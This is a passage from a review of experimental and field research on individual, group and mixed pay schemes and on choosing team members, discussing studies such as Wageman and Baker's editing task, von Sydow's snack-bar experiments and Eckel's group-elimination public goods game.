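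The comparison is more informative if the benchmark is the total the same people would produce separately. In a modular task, that total equals what they produce together. If four clerks enter 420 forms in separate rooms but only 380 in one room, working together has reduced their output. Most comparisons with the best or an average individual can't show this. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, participants thought of ways to group food items, and groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. The study counted this as a group advantage, but three people working separately might have produced more in total, depending on how many fewer ideas the other two had and how many ideas overlapped.

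Individual rewards can be harmless even when working together lowers a group's output. If the four clerks lose ten minutes to a meeting every morning regardless of how they work, the group produces less, but each extra form a clerk completes still adds one to the total. The time groups spent agreeing on a room assignment may be partly a loss of this kind, since it hardly varied with the problem. An unchanged total also doesn't prove that the task is modular, because help from some members may cancel out harm from others.

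The effect of rewarding individuals depends on whether raising a member's own score also raises the group's total. In the number game, comparing the group's speed with one person's shows that having to coordinate slows the group, but not which members should have kept their numbers unchanged.

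## Laboratory experiments on individual, group and mixed pay

To find out whether the best way to pay a group depends on its task, an experimenter has to vary both the pay and the task. If groups that build one tower together do better when paid equal shares, equal shares may suit that task in particular or groups in general. Only a second task can separate these explanations, and many pay experiments have used just one.

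Individual pay also means different things in different experiments. Suppose three people place 50, 30 and 10 blocks, and the group earns one cent per block. Equal shares give each person 30 cents. A piece rate, which pays people for their own output, gives them 50, 30 and 10 cents. Winner-take-all pay gives all 90 cents to the person who placed the most blocks.

If the second person hides some blocks so that the first places only 20, the group's earnings fall to 60 cents. The second person then loses 10 cents under equal shares, still earns 30 cents under a piece rate, and earns 60 cents instead of nothing under winner-take-all pay. Members therefore have no reason to help one another under a piece rate, and they can gain by harming one another under competitive pay.

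Some competitive schemes look like piece rates because they pay in proportion to output. If the group divides a fixed 90 cents this way, hiding the blocks raises the second person's share from 30 cents to 45.

Miller and Hamblin (1963), in *Interdependence, Differential Rewarding, and Productivity*, used a similar idea to explain why earlier studies of cooperation and competition seemed to contradict one another. They argued that unequal rewards encourage people to produce more but also to block others from producing. Which effect matters more depends on how interdependent the task is, and their own experiment supported this.

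### One tower or three

In *Group productivity and process*, Rosenbaum and colleagues (1980) had 210 undergraduates stack blocks in groups of three. Some groups built a single tower, while in others each member built a separate one. Points went to all members of a group equally, to each in proportion to their contribution, or only to the most productive member.

When groups built a single tower, they were more productive under equal pay or pay proportional to each member's contribution than under winner-take-all pay. When members built separate towers, the pay scheme made no difference to productivity. This fits Miller and Hamblin's argument, since people who build separate towers have little opportunity to get in each other's way. The single-tower result also shows why the kind of individual pay matters, because groups produced less under winner-take-all pay than under proportional pay,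 although both reward individuals.

People building separate towers did not work harder for individual pay than for equal shares, although the theory of free riding predicts that they would on a modular task like this one. Stacking blocks for points in front of two other people may have motivated them enough without a personal reward.

A second experiment, with 154 undergraduates, combined equal shares with proportional or competitive pay. Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded that even a small competitive component lowered productivity. According to Dang (2004), in *Effects of Reward Interdependence on Team Performance*, members divided 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% or 0% of the reward equally. Dang reports that when the rest was proportional to contribution, fully equal pay did better than the other four splits, which did not differ from one another.

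When any pay not shared equally went to the top performer, fully equal pay did better than sharing 50% or 0% equally, but not detectably better than sharing 80% or 20%. It is hard to see why a half-competitive scheme would do more harm than a four-fifths competitive one, so chance probably explains part of this pattern. The experiment provides stronger evidence that competition can hurt performance on a shared task than about how much competition a group can tolerate.

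### Editors who need each other's knowledge

Wageman and Baker (1997) varied more finely how much partners depended on each other and how they shared their reward. They had 56 pairs correct errors in technical writing. Depending on the condition, members knew enough to correct all, two thirds or half of the errors in their own part, and needed their partner's knowledge for the rest. The pairs divided their reward equally, in proportion to each member's output, or half equally and half by output.

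Wageman and Baker's model predicted that the effect of pay would depend on the task. As Dang explains, they assumed that equal shares encourage teamwork but also free riding. A simple example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose each correction earns the pair one point:

| Pay rule | A member's gain from one more correction of their own | A member's gain from one more correction by the partner |
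|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 0 |
| Half proportional, half equal | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If answering a question takes as long as making 0.4 corrections but lets the partner make one more, the pair gains 0.6 points. Under the mixed rule, the member who answers gives up 0.3 points and gains 0.25, so answering leaves that member worse off. Under equal shares, the member gives up 0.2 points and gains 0.5. But if the partner never needs help, the only effect of equal shares is to halve the reward for working compared with individual pay.

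As predicted, equal pay worked best for the most interdependent version of the task, mixed pay for the intermediate version and proportional pay for the independent one. However, each of the nine combinations of task and pay had only about six pairs, so the ranking of pay schemes within any one version is uncertain.

Wageman and Baker were surprised to find that pay affected performance but not how much the partners cooperated, which depended only on the task. They warned that a firm that redesigns work without changing pay may see more cooperation and mistake it for better performance.

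The design may have left little room for pay to affect cooperation. Participants who could correct only half of their errors alone had to share knowledge with their partner to do well under any pay scheme, and those who could correct all of them didn't need help. Pay could have had more effect in a task where help was useful but optional.

Other experiments have not consistently reproduced the effect on performance. Allen, Sargent and Bradley used a similar editing task in 2003, with two levels of each factor, and found that the effect of pay on performance did not depend on the task. As in the earlier experiment, the task affected how much people helped, but pay did not. Dang also describes an experiment by Gordon and colleagues in which 32 teams of three directed garbage trucks through a simulated city. Teams that shared the reward equally performed no differently from teams whose reward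 was half equal and half proportional.

Dang's own experiment, with 80 teams of three, suggests how pay could change behaviour without changing team performance. When more of the reward depended on the team, members put more effort into working with one another and less into their own tasks. Both kinds of effort improved performance, so the increase in one could offset the decrease in the other.

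### Speed, accuracy and help in a radar game

Researchers at Michigan State University and elsewhere have used a command-and-control simulation to study pay. Four people watch a map on networked computers, and each guards one quarter of a restricted airspace. They must identify the vehicles that appear, disable enemy ones quickly and avoid hitting friendly ones.

In *Cooperation, competition, and team performance* (Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2003), 75 teams played under either competitive or cooperative rewards. The competitive teams were faster but less accurate. Some of the same researchers later explained that speed depends mostly on a player's own effort, while avoiding mistakes may require information from teammates. The better pay scheme can therefore differ between parts of the same task.

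Teams of extroverted and agreeable people did better with cooperative rewards, while teams low on these traits did better with competitive ones. Pay had the largest effect on the weakest performers.

Teams can also carry habits from one pay scheme into the next. Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Cutthroat cooperation*, found that teams that switched from competitive to cooperative rewards still behaved much like competitive teams. They were fast but less accurate, and they shared less information than other cooperative teams, which partly explained their lower accuracy. Switching from cooperative to competitive rewards was easier.

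In a 2009 follow-up with 75 teams, Moon, Ilgen and colleagues again found that teams with a competitive history performed worse under cooperative rewards. The disadvantage disappeared when the teams discussed who should take which role, partly because they then coordinated better. This suggests that a group leaving a competitive pay scheme may need to change how it works as well as how it is paid.

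Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011), in *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, tested whether mixing individual and group incentives could combine the advantages of both. They assigned 304 students to 76 teams and gave one member of each team half the workload, so that the other three had a good reason to help. Each team played for 30 minutes at the same time as a team in another room.

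Under group pay, each member of the higher-scoring team received $10. Under mixed pay, members received $5 if their team won and another $5 if they outscored the person in the same seat in the other room. They were therefore competing with a stranger and had nothing to gain by harming a teammate.

Players could still lose by helping a colleague. Each second an enemy spent in a player's area reduced that player's individual score and the team's score, but not the other players' individual scores. A player who left their own area to protect a colleague's therefore risked their own score to prevent a loss that would appear only in the colleague's score and the team's. The task thus had a spillover that individual scores omit, even though Barnes and colleagues classify the task as additive because the team's score is a sum.

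Compared with group pay, mixed pay had these effects:

- Players were faster, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.
- They made about half an error more each.
- They carried out about 2.8 more actions in their own areas, where the average was 60.
- They destroyed about 1.3 fewer enemies in teammates' areas, where the average was 5.

Teams with mixed pay also had lower overall scores, though pay explained only about 3% of the variation. The overall result depended on the scoring rules, under which teams lost 25 points for a mistaken attack and earned 5 for a correct one. Barnes and colleagues caution that mixed pay might do better in a task where speed mattered more and mistakes less.

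The experiment had no group with purely individual pay, so it can't show whether the effect of mixed pay fell between those of individual and group pay or was the same as that of individual pay. The paper cites a 2007 experiment by Quigley and colleagues that included all three. In that experiment, which had sixty pairs, pairs shared less information under mixed or individual pay than under group pay, with no significant difference between mixed and individual pay.

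These findings seem to conflict with the model in *Incentives That Induce Task-Related Effort, Helping, and Knowledge Sharing in Workgroups*, where mixed pay was necessary because the recipient of help also had to make an effort. In the radar game, a player benefits without doing anything when a teammate destroys an enemy, so the individual reward discourages the helper and isn't needed to motivate the recipient.

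### A manager who divides the bonus

Arnold and Tafkov (2015), in *Managerial Discretion and Task Interdependence in Teams*, kept the task the same and changed only the rule that turned individual work into team output. They put 188 students into teams of one manager and three employees. In each of six periods, the employees had 240 seconds to decode numbers into letters. They could add decoded items to their own count or a teammate's, and could see all three counts as they worked.

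Team output depended on the sum of the three counts, the lowest count or the highest count. The employees received 30% of team output as a bonus, split either equally or in proportions the manager chose. The manager had imprecise information about each employee's work and earned more when the team produced more.

The table shows average team output:

| Team output depended on | Equal shares | Manager divided the bonus | Change |
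|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the counts | 3,531 | 3,866 | +9% |
| The lowest count | 3,341 | 2,991 | −10% |
| The highest count | 2,803 | 1,870 | −33% |

The effect of the manager's discretion clearly depended on the task. The gain in the additive task was barely significant, the loss in the highest-count task was significant, and the loss in the lowest-count task could be due to chance.

To do well in the highest-count task, all three employees had to work on the same count. Teams lost 20% of their potential output by failing to do this when the bonus was shared equally, and 46% when the manager divided it. The managers made matters worse by paying for wasted effort. They gave an employee about 2.4 points for each item that counted towards team output and about 1.6 for each item that did not, so employees could earn a good bonus by working hard on the wrong count.

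Team members also felt less united in all three tasks when the manager divided the bonus, but this did little damage in the additive task, where they did not have to coordinate.

Under equal shares in the additive task, employees kept working even though a purely selfish employee would have free ridden by stopping immediately. Each item an employee decoded earned the team 6 points, of which the employee received 2. But employees also earned a point for every second left when they stopped, so decoding an item, which took about 3.9 seconds, meant giving up about 3.9 points. They still decoded about 59 items each, which at that speed takes about 230 of the 240 seconds. When managers divided the bonus, employees worked faster but did not work longer.

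The experiment has two weaknesses. Arnold and Tafkov ran only one session for each combination of task and pay, so anything unusual about a session could look like an effect of the pay scheme. They also did not let employees talk, and a team that could agree in advance on which count to raise would probably lose much less than 33%.

*The Effect of Task Interdependence and Type of Incentive Contract*, another accounting experiment, varies the type of contract rather than how the reward is divided. It compares a piece rate with a budget-based contract, which ties pay to a performance target. In an additive task, groups performed better with the budget-based contract, and commitment to the goal accounted for the effect. The researchers did not find this advantage when the task was interdependent.

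One possible reason is that a target specifies how much members should produce but not how to coordinate their actions. However, failing to find an advantage doesn't prove that there was none. The experiment also compares a target with a steady rate, not individual with group pay. It therefore supports the broader claim that the effects of incentives depend on the task, but it can't show whether a firm should choose individual or group pay.

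### A prize on top of team pay

Firms often add a personal bonus to team pay. Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?*, studied this with 264 people in 66 teams of four at the University of Innsbruck. Participants chose numbers to represent effort, help and sabotage, and paid a cost for each. A member's output was

output = ability × (own effort + help received − sabotage received)

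Ability was 1 for low-ability members and 2 for high-ability members. Everyone received a quarter of a point for each unit the team produced. In some rounds, one member also won a prize of 100 or 500 points, and each member's chance of winning equaled their share of the team's output.

Standard theory predicts that the prize will leave team output unchanged. In a team of four low-ability members, a 100-point prize should raise each member's effort by 18.75 and lower the help they get from each of their three teammates by 6.25, which cancels the gain. Any change in output therefore shows that the prize changed effort and total help by different amounts.

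| Team | Output with no prize | Output with a prize of 100 | Output with a prize of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four low-ability members | 197 | 144 | 187 |
| Two of each ability | 468 | 364 | 414 |
| Four high-ability members | 605 | 483 | 578 |

The smaller prize significantly lowered output in teams with at least two high-ability members. Output with the larger prize did not differ significantly from output with no prize. In teams of four low-ability members, average effort rose from 24 with no prize to 33 with the smaller prize and 58 with the larger one. The average help given to each teammate fell from 8.3 with no prize to 0.7 with the smaller prize. The larger prize produced net sabotage of 5.5, much less than the theoretical prediction of 21.5.

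Without a prize, these low-ability members also free rode less than expected. Their effort was 24, roughly halfway between what a selfish member would have chosen (about 10) and the level that maximised the team's total payoff (about 39).

All the teams played eight rounds without a prize before playing any with one, so help may have fallen partly because people became less generous over time. Dutcher and colleagues reversed the order of the prizes in some sessions, so order is less of a concern when comparing the two prizes. The experiment used a single kind of task, in which help was always possible. The individual reward was a contest within the team, so the experiment doesn't show what a piece rate would have done.

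Contests between groups have different effects from contests within them, because teammates win or lose together. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, compared several group schemes and found that groups produced more under schemes based on relative performance than under those based on a target. A group's performance also depended on its experience under the previous scheme, much as Johnson and colleagues later found in the radar game.

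### Averages across studies

*Comparisons of the effects of individual and collective performance-related pay on performance* (Wood, Leoni and Ladley, 2023) reviews research that directly compares the two kinds of pay, including team bonuses and profit-sharing. According to the University of Leicester's summary, individual incentives did not outperform collective ones in any study, and collective systems, alone or in combination, did better in 61% of studies.

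A count of studies doesn't show how large the differences were, and it can hide differences between tasks. Wageman and Baker's experiment would count as one study, although a different pay scheme did best at each level of interdependence.

Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, pooled 146 studies of individual and team incentives, with 31,861 participants, and drew practical lessons about distributing rewards and composing teams. But even a precise average for each kind of incentive would not show which is better for a given group, because experimenters tend to offer team incentives for team tasks and individual incentives for work that people do alone.

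The evidence on task interdependence itself is less precise. In 1998, DeMatteo, Eby and Sundstrom reviewed studies from 1985 to 1997. In the laboratory experiments, tying members' rewards together had no direct effect on performance, and its effect always depended on the task. This agrees with the theory but shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

Reviewers also need to separate piece rates, which pay people for their own output, from competition. A 1981 meta-analysis of 122 studies, which the accounting scholar James Martin has summarised, distinguished cooperation, cooperation combined with competition between groups, competition between individuals, and individual work. Reviewers who group the last two as "individual rewards" could attribute harm caused by rivalry to piece rates.

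More recent experiments still compare cooperation with competition. In *Meeting the challenge of workplace change*, 62 teams of three students in China played a card game, and cooperative rewards helped them adapt to changing conditions better than competitive ones. This is further evidence against rivalry within a team, but it adds nothing on piece rates.

### Students, short sessions and small stakes

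Most participants in these experiments were students who had just met and would work together only briefly. Those in the radar game played for half an hour and could win $10. Barnes and colleagues defend laboratory experiments on the grounds that effect sizes in laboratory and field studies correlate at above 0.7 across psychological research. They also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, which found that financial incentives had stronger effects in the field than in the laboratory.

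These replies show that laboratory results are often informative, but don't settle the choice between individual and group pay. If incentives in general are stronger at work, the extra effort and the loss of help could both be larger there, and either could increase more.

Small stakes probably make group pay look better than it would in a job. Employees who decoded numbers for 230 seconds gave up less than two dollars by not stopping early, and they might be less generous if the same choice cost them a month's wages. A summary from LMU Munich describes an experiment outside the laboratory with nearly 1,000 teams and about 4,000 people. A team bonus more than doubled the chance of solving a problem within 45 minutes. This is good evidence that team bonuses can motivate people, but 45 minutes is too short to show whether members would start to free ride over a year.

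Short sessions may also make group pay look worse. Colleagues who work together for years can learn whom to trust, and can respond if someone slacks, as in Che and Yoo's model of repeated work. Strangers in a laboratory have little chance to do either. A team's past experience can also complicate comparisons. The repair teams in Wageman's 1995 study at Xerox had a history of individual incentives, and Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that habits from the old scheme could have affected how the teams responded to the new ones.

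## Experiments on choosing and removing group members

Managers decide who belongs to a group as well as how to reward its members. They often have performance figures for each person and for the whole team, and the two sets of figures can support different choices. Von Sydow, Braus and Hahn (2019), in *On the Ignorance of Group-Level Effects*, tested what people do when this happens.

### A snack bar with five workers

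Participants played a personnel manager at a snack bar with five workers, four of whom worked each day. For each day, participants saw photographs of the four, how much each had earned for the company and the team's total. One of the five earned the least but raised the others' earnings. Von Sydow and colleagues call this worker the "altruist", but the term refers only to this pattern of earnings. Participants learned nothing about the workers' motives or behaviour.

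In the simplest version, the average daily earnings were:

| | Helpful worker present | Helpful worker absent |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful worker | €1,600 | – |
| Each other worker | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| Team total | €10,600 | €8,000 |

When the helpful worker replaces another worker, the team loses €400 in that position but gains €1,000 from each of the three colleagues, so the total rises by €2,600.

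This is a spillover without an interaction effect. An ordinary worker always adds €2,000 to the total. The helpful worker adds €4,600, of which €1,600 is direct and €3,000 comes through the others, but only the €1,600 appears in the individual records.

In other versions, the ordinary workers also differed from one another. In the most varied one, they earned €2,600, €2,200, €1,800 and €1,400 on days without the helpful worker, and €1,000 more each on days with them. The best team leaves out the weakest of these four and averages €11,200. Even the worst team that includes the helpful worker averages €10,000, €2,000 more than the team without.

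The experiment had 120 online participants, who each saw 40 days of figures. After every tenth day, they rated the workers and chose four of them for another day, with instructions to maximize the company's profit. At the end, about three quarters of the participants left out the helpful worker, compared with the one fifth expected if they had chosen at random. The helpful worker also had the lowest average rating in every version and at every stage.

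The participants compared individuals' figures carefully but overlooked a much larger difference between teams. In the most varied version, their average ratings put the four ordinary workers in the right order, even though each differed from the next by only €400 a day.

Only ten participants commented on effects between workers or on differences between individual and team results. One of them noticed that total earnings fell whenever a certain low earner was missing, and concluded that this worker improved the others' work. All ten kept the helpful worker in their final team, compared with 17% of the other participants.

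The ratings alone would be weaker evidence, because the question asked about each worker's "contribution", which could mean the worker's own earnings. The team choice doesn't have this ambiguity, since participants knew they had to maximize the company's profit.

Random variation in the figures can't explain the error either. Each worker's daily earnings had a standard deviation of €600. Von Sydow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the helpful worker's presence and the team's total, but independent variation of that size would give only about 0.73 in the simplest version. Even at that lower correlation, the difference between teams with and without the helpful worker would be nearly seven times its standard error after 40 days.

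### Harmful workers and hidden individual figures

A second experiment, also with 120 participants, reversed the pattern. The highest-earning worker made €3,400 a day but lowered each colleague's earnings from €3,000 to €2,000. Teams averaged €9,400 with this worker and €12,000 without.

After ten days, 9% of participants left out the harmful worker. After 40 days, 23% did, barely more than the 20% expected from random choices. However, 21% commented on effects between workers or on the difference between individual and team results, compared with 8% in the first experiment. People may therefore notice harm slightly more easily than help, but most chose by individual earnings in both cases.

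A third experiment tested whether people were unable to see the pattern in the team totals or just didn't look for it. It had 122 participants, who saw 80 days of figures for a team with a helpful worker. Half of them saw individual earnings and team totals, as before, and the rest saw only the totals and the photographs of who had worked. The table shows their final choices:

| Final choice | Individual earnings and team totals | Team totals only |
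|---|---|---|
| Left out the helpful worker (other workers equal) | 70% | Under 5% |
| Left out the helpful worker (other workers unequal) | 59% | 3% |
| Chose the best possible team (other workers unequal) | 34% | 59% |

Participants who saw only totals had learned to keep the helpful worker by the first test, after 20 days. Hiding accurate information made people less able to tell the ordinary workers apart in their ratings, but it led them to choose the best possible team more often.

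This advantage depends on the task. In a modular task, hiding the individual records would only make it harder to tell who was most valuable.

### Attempts to reduce the error

Smaller teams help somewhat. Von Sydow, Braus and Hahn (2017), in *Overcoming the Tragedy of Personnel Evaluation?*, showed 158 participants 72 days of figures for shifts of two, three, four or six people. The helpful worker earned €1,500 and, as before, added €1,000 to each colleague's earnings. This worker's presence raised the total from €4,000 to €4,500 in a shift of two, and from €12,000 to €16,500 in a shift of six.

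Participants nevertheless did best with shifts of two, where the effect on the total was smallest, probably because they had only one colleague to watch and could easily see the change in that person's earnings. They also rated the helpful worker higher when six workers were divided into two groups of three than when all six were shown as one group. But even with the smallest shifts, most participants rated the most useful worker as the worst.

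Encouraging people to think about teamwork had a smaller effect. In *Thinking Locally or Globally?* (von Sydow, Braus and Hahn, 2019), 121 participants again played managers of a shop. Three groups first read a speech by the company's retired founder that stressed individual performance, teamwork or both, and a fourth read no speech. Those who had read about teamwork were more likely to keep the helpful worker at the end, but that worker's average rating remained low in all four groups.

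In another experiment with 172 participants, the researchers switched between individual and team figures every ten or twenty days, but this helped less than they had hoped. They also asked separately about each worker's own earnings, effect on colleagues and overall contribution. The answers suggested that participants had noticed part of the helpful worker's effect on colleagues. On average, those who had seen both kinds of figures thought the helpful worker influenced colleagues more than the lowest-earning ordinary worker did, and about as much as the middle two.

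They also believed that higher earners helped their colleagues more, although no ordinary worker affected the others. Von Sydow and colleagues concluded that the neglect of team effects was "not at all a total one", but that most people still greatly underestimated them. In *On the Malleability and Stability of Ignoring Group-Level Effects* (von Sydow, Braus and Hahn, 2020), the researchers told participants outright that there might be a team player. The published abstract gives no results, so it is unclear whether this more direct hint works better.

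Some of these papers also report the same experiment, so counting papers overstates the amount of independent evidence. The experiment with team totals appears in both the 2017 paper on team size and the main 2019 article, and the experiment on harmful workers also appears in two papers.

### Removing individuals or whole groups

A manager who chooses between groups may not need to work out who helps whom. Von Sydow and Braus (2017), in *Altruist vs Egoist Detection and Individual vs Group Selection in Personnel Management*, gave 119 participants ten workers to manage over 81 days. At regular intervals, participants saw two groups of three workers. Some had to remove three individuals of their choice, while others had to remove one of the two groups. The removed workers missed the next seven days.

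One worker was always either helpful or harmful. A group with the helpful worker earned an average total of €7,500 (1,500 + 2 × 3,000), compared with €6,000 for a group of three ordinary workers. Participants who removed the group with the lower total would therefore usually keep the helpful worker, but those who removed the three lowest earners would not.

Participants who removed groups made much better choices, and their workers earned more. But these participants were no better at naming the most and least useful workers when asked at the end. As with Muir's hens, group selection worked without anyone having to identify who helped or harmed the others.

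In the experiment, group selection could remove two ordinary workers along with a harmful colleague without any loss, because all the ordinary workers were equally productive. A firm that closed a whole team, by contrast, could lose good people who had merely worked with a harmful colleague.

Removing individuals also affected what participants could learn, because a manager who dismisses a helpful worker no longer observes days with that worker and so has less evidence that the decision was a mistake. Comments showing an understanding of team effects were somewhat more common in the conditions where participants tended to keep the unusual worker, though this difference could be due to chance.

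### How closely this resembles real evaluation

The snack bar's helpful worker raises every colleague's earnings by half on every shift. Effects this large and consistent are probably rare, so the experiments exaggerate what a firm would lose by ignoring them. But the size of the effect should also have made it easier to find. A worker who raised colleagues' earnings by 5% could still be worth more than the individual record shows, but a manager would find this much harder to see in daily totals.

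The experiments also made individual and team results conflict as much as possible. In many jobs, good workers may also help others the most. Von Sydow and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which employees who helped others tended to receive better performance ratings and, to a lesser extent, greater rewards. Managers may have noticed the benefits to the team or simply approved of helpful behaviour.

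Participants could not see any such behaviour, because the screen showed only faces and numbers. A real manager may watch a worker calm an angry customer, or hear from employees which colleague taught them the job. Von Sydow and colleagues expect managers who work closely with their teams to make fewer errors, but point out that larger firms increasingly use performance figures to evaluate people from a distance. The experiments are closer to that kind of evaluation, although the participants were online workers paid a dollar or two, not trained managers. The researchers screened out people who had misunderstood the task, and an attention test at the end did not predict who noticed the team effect.

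The task was easier than real evaluation in one respect, because chance decided who worked each day. In a real snack bar, someone who always worked on Saturdays would seem to raise everyone's sales, even if the customers came only because it was the weekend.

### Testing the same people in several teams

Weidmann and Deming (2020), in *Team Players*, used random assignment to find people who improve their teams by more than their own skill would predict. They first tested people alone on three tasks: memorizing words, pictures and stories; finding the highest value of a hidden mathematical function in 15 guesses; and completing patterns of shapes. The same people then came to a laboratory and did similar tasks in random groups of three. Each group had one member from each of the top, middle and bottom thirds of the people in that session, so the groups had similar levels of skill.

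The final data included 255 people in 343 groups, and most people worked in four groups. Weidmann and Deming calculated a "team player index" for each person in four steps:

1. Predict each group's score on a task from its members' individual scores on that task.
2. Subtract the prediction from the group's actual score.
3. Average this difference over the three tasks.
4. Average the result over all the groups that the person joined.

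If a group does better than predicted, any of its three members could be the reason, or the three may have worked well together. But if one of them joins three more groups with different partners and those groups also do better than predicted, that person is the likely cause.

The index is narrower than a marginal contribution because it excludes the person's own skill. In Weidmann and Deming's example, a chess grandmaster would improve any chess team but would count as a team player only if the team improved by more than the grandmaster's skill predicts.

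A person one standard deviation above average in this quality raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 60% as much as a person one standard deviation above average in skill at the task. To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers simulated reassigning people to groups 5,000 times. About 3% of these reassignments produced a larger effect.

An employer choosing between applicants would care about their total effect, including skill. When Weidmann and Deming did not adjust for skill, the figure rose from 0.13 to 0.24. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, skill accounts for nearly three quarters of the variation in how much people improved their groups. (Weidmann and Deming say about half, which is closer to the fall in the standard deviation.)

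The experiment provides stronger evidence that team players exist than that any particular person is one. Four groups are too few to estimate one person's effect precisely. The researchers also tested the index on a new task, in which 85 groups worked out which number each letter of a code stood for. Groups with a higher average index did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later analysis found a clearer advantage for groups with at least one very strong team player, but the researchers chose the cut-off for "very strong" after planning the study.

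People with a higher index also tended to do better on a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes. The correlation was only 0.17, partly because four groups give a rough measure of the index. Intelligence, personality, age, gender and education did not predict the index.

The memory task suggests how team players might help. In 92% of groups, each member memorized a different kind of material, so the group's score was close to a sum of separate parts. Yet a one-standard-deviation increase in the teammates' average score on the eyes test raised a member's own memory score by 0.09 standard deviations. Weidmann and Deming suggest that socially skilled people encourage others to try harder. If so, even a task with separate parts can have positive spillovers.

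Groups with a strong team player were also less likely to finish the shapes task early, which fits this explanation because groups that hurried scored lower. Participants received a fixed payment, so encouragement from teammates may have mattered more than it would in a job with performance pay.

The index is an average over different teams, so it measures a person's usual effect on others and can miss their effect in a particular combination. For example, a rally navigator might be invaluable when paired with a driver and useless when paired with another navigator. The navigator's average would look mediocre, even though a selector could build a winning crew around them.

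### Skill and social perceptiveness in the same experiment

Weidmann and Deming kept the groups' skill levels similar to make other qualities easier to detect. A manager also needs to know how much those qualities matter compared with skill. Almaatouq and colleagues studied this with the same room-assignment problem they had used to compare groups with individuals.

In one preregistered experiment, *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (2024) varied group members' average skill, how much their skills differed, how well they read other people's emotions, and how much their thinking styles differed. Average skill mattered more to performance than the other three features combined, although the ability to read emotions and differences in skill also predicted performance.

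This is consistent with the evidence for team players. In Weidmann and Deming's experiment, skill at the task also had a larger effect than the team player index. One good solver can improve the whole group's answer to the room problem, so skill may matter more there than in a job where colleagues depend on one another's goodwill. If a manager can't observe people in several teams, a test of the relevant skill is probably a better first guide than a test of social perceptiveness.

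### Eliminating the lowest-earning groups

People can respond to the prospect of removal before anyone is removed. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, tested this with 168 students in Valencia. The students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each round, every member received 50 units and decided how many to put into a group account. Each unit in the account paid half a unit to every member, including the contributor.

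Contributing a unit therefore leaves the contributor half a unit worse off but gives the other three members 1.5 units in total. If everyone contributes everything, each member ends the round with 100 units, compared with 50 if nobody contributes. But if three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider gets 125 and the others get 75 each. This makes the game a social dilemma, like the prisoner's dilemma.

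The students knew from the start that there would be two blocks of ten rounds. Eckel and colleagues compared four treatments:

- In the baseline, everyone played both blocks, and nobody compared the groups.
- In group comparison, students learned after the first block whether their group was among the lowest-earning third, but every group kept playing.
- In individual elimination, the lowest-earning third of all students stopped playing after the first block, and the rest formed new groups.
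- In group elimination, the lowest-earning third of groups stopped playing, and the other groups continued unchanged.

Students who had to stop still received 50 units per round, but they could no longer gain from the group account. The researchers announced these rules before the first round. The table shows the average share of the 50 units that students contributed:

| Treatment | First block | Second block |
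|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35% | 25% |
| Group comparison | 42% | 35% |
| Individual elimination | 36% | 23% |
| Group elimination | 92% | 62% |

Only the threat to groups had a clear effect. Telling students how their group ranked did not raise contributions significantly, and the threat to individuals had no detectable effect, so neither rivalry nor fear of elimination alone can explain the 92%. The threat to individuals also gave people another reason to free ride, since the free rider with 125 units is safer than the three contributors with 75 each.

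Standard theory predicts that even group elimination should fail. If everyone is selfish and expects others to be selfish, nobody will contribute in the second block. Survivors will then earn 50 units per round, the same as those who have stopped playing, so they gain nothing by surviving. But students who expected some cooperation to continue had a reason to protect their group. Survivors contributed 31 units per round on average and so earned 81, or 310 more over ten rounds than students who had stopped playing. Keeping all 50 units in one round of the first block gained a member only 25. Free riding for one round was therefore not worthwhile if it lowered the group's chance of survival by more than about 8 percentage points.

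Students contributed 92% in the first block, before the researchers had eliminated anyone, so the high contributions could not have come from a change in who survived. Members of the eliminated groups had contributed nearly as much as the survivors, so elimination did little to separate cooperative people from selfish ones.

In the second block, after the threat of elimination had ended, contributions fell from 85% at the start to 28% in the last round, when they no longer differed significantly from those in the other treatments. Only two of the eight surviving groups were still contributing more than half of their units. This is further evidence that elimination had not left mainly cooperative people, because their contributions should have stayed high.

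Eckel and colleagues describe their result as support for Darwin's idea that competition between groups encourages cooperation within them. It supports the part of that idea about how people behave under such competition. However, group elimination worked as a group incentive, like group pay, rather than as selection, like breeding. Muir's hens could not know that he would reject the families with the worst cages, so their improvement had to come from which birds bred. To measure the corresponding effect in people, an experimenter would have to eliminate groups without warning, over many rounds, and let new groups learn from the survivors.

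## Evidence from workplaces and sports teams

Firms and sports leagues keep records of what people produce over years of working together. But managers rarely assign tasks, pay or colleagues at random, so researchers often cannot tell from these records whether a pay scheme or a choice of members caused a result.

### Repair technicians at Xerox

Wageman (1995), in *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness*, studied a pay change at Xerox covering 150 existing teams of repair technicians. Some teams had individual tasks, such as each technician looking after separate customers. Others had group tasks, which members did together, or hybrid tasks that combined the two. The company then introduced individual, group or hybrid rewards, allowing nine combinations of task and reward.

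Teams performed best when the task and the reward were either both purely individual or both purely group-based. Hybrid teams performed quite poorly, and they also did badly on Wageman's measures of how well members worked together and how satisfied they were.

Teams whose task and reward matched did well, as theory predicts. The poor results for hybrids are harder to explain, since mixed pay suited partly dependent partners in Wageman and Baker's later editing experiment. Perhaps technicians with hybrid tasks had to keep switching between working alone and working together, and never became good at either. The students in the laboratory edited one short text and didn't have to develop habits for both ways of working.

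Habits from the teams' earlier individual incentives may have made group rewards look worse than they would in a team that had always had them. But this history can't easily explain why teams with group tasks and group rewards were among the best, since teams should have found it easier to adapt to hybrid rewards, which kept part of the old scheme, than to pure group rewards.

The teams also already had their tasks when the pay changed. If better managers had been more likely to organize work for whole groups, their teams might have done well under any pay scheme. Dividing 150 teams evenly among nine combinations would put only about 17 in each, so the results support the broad pattern more strongly than the rank of any one combination.

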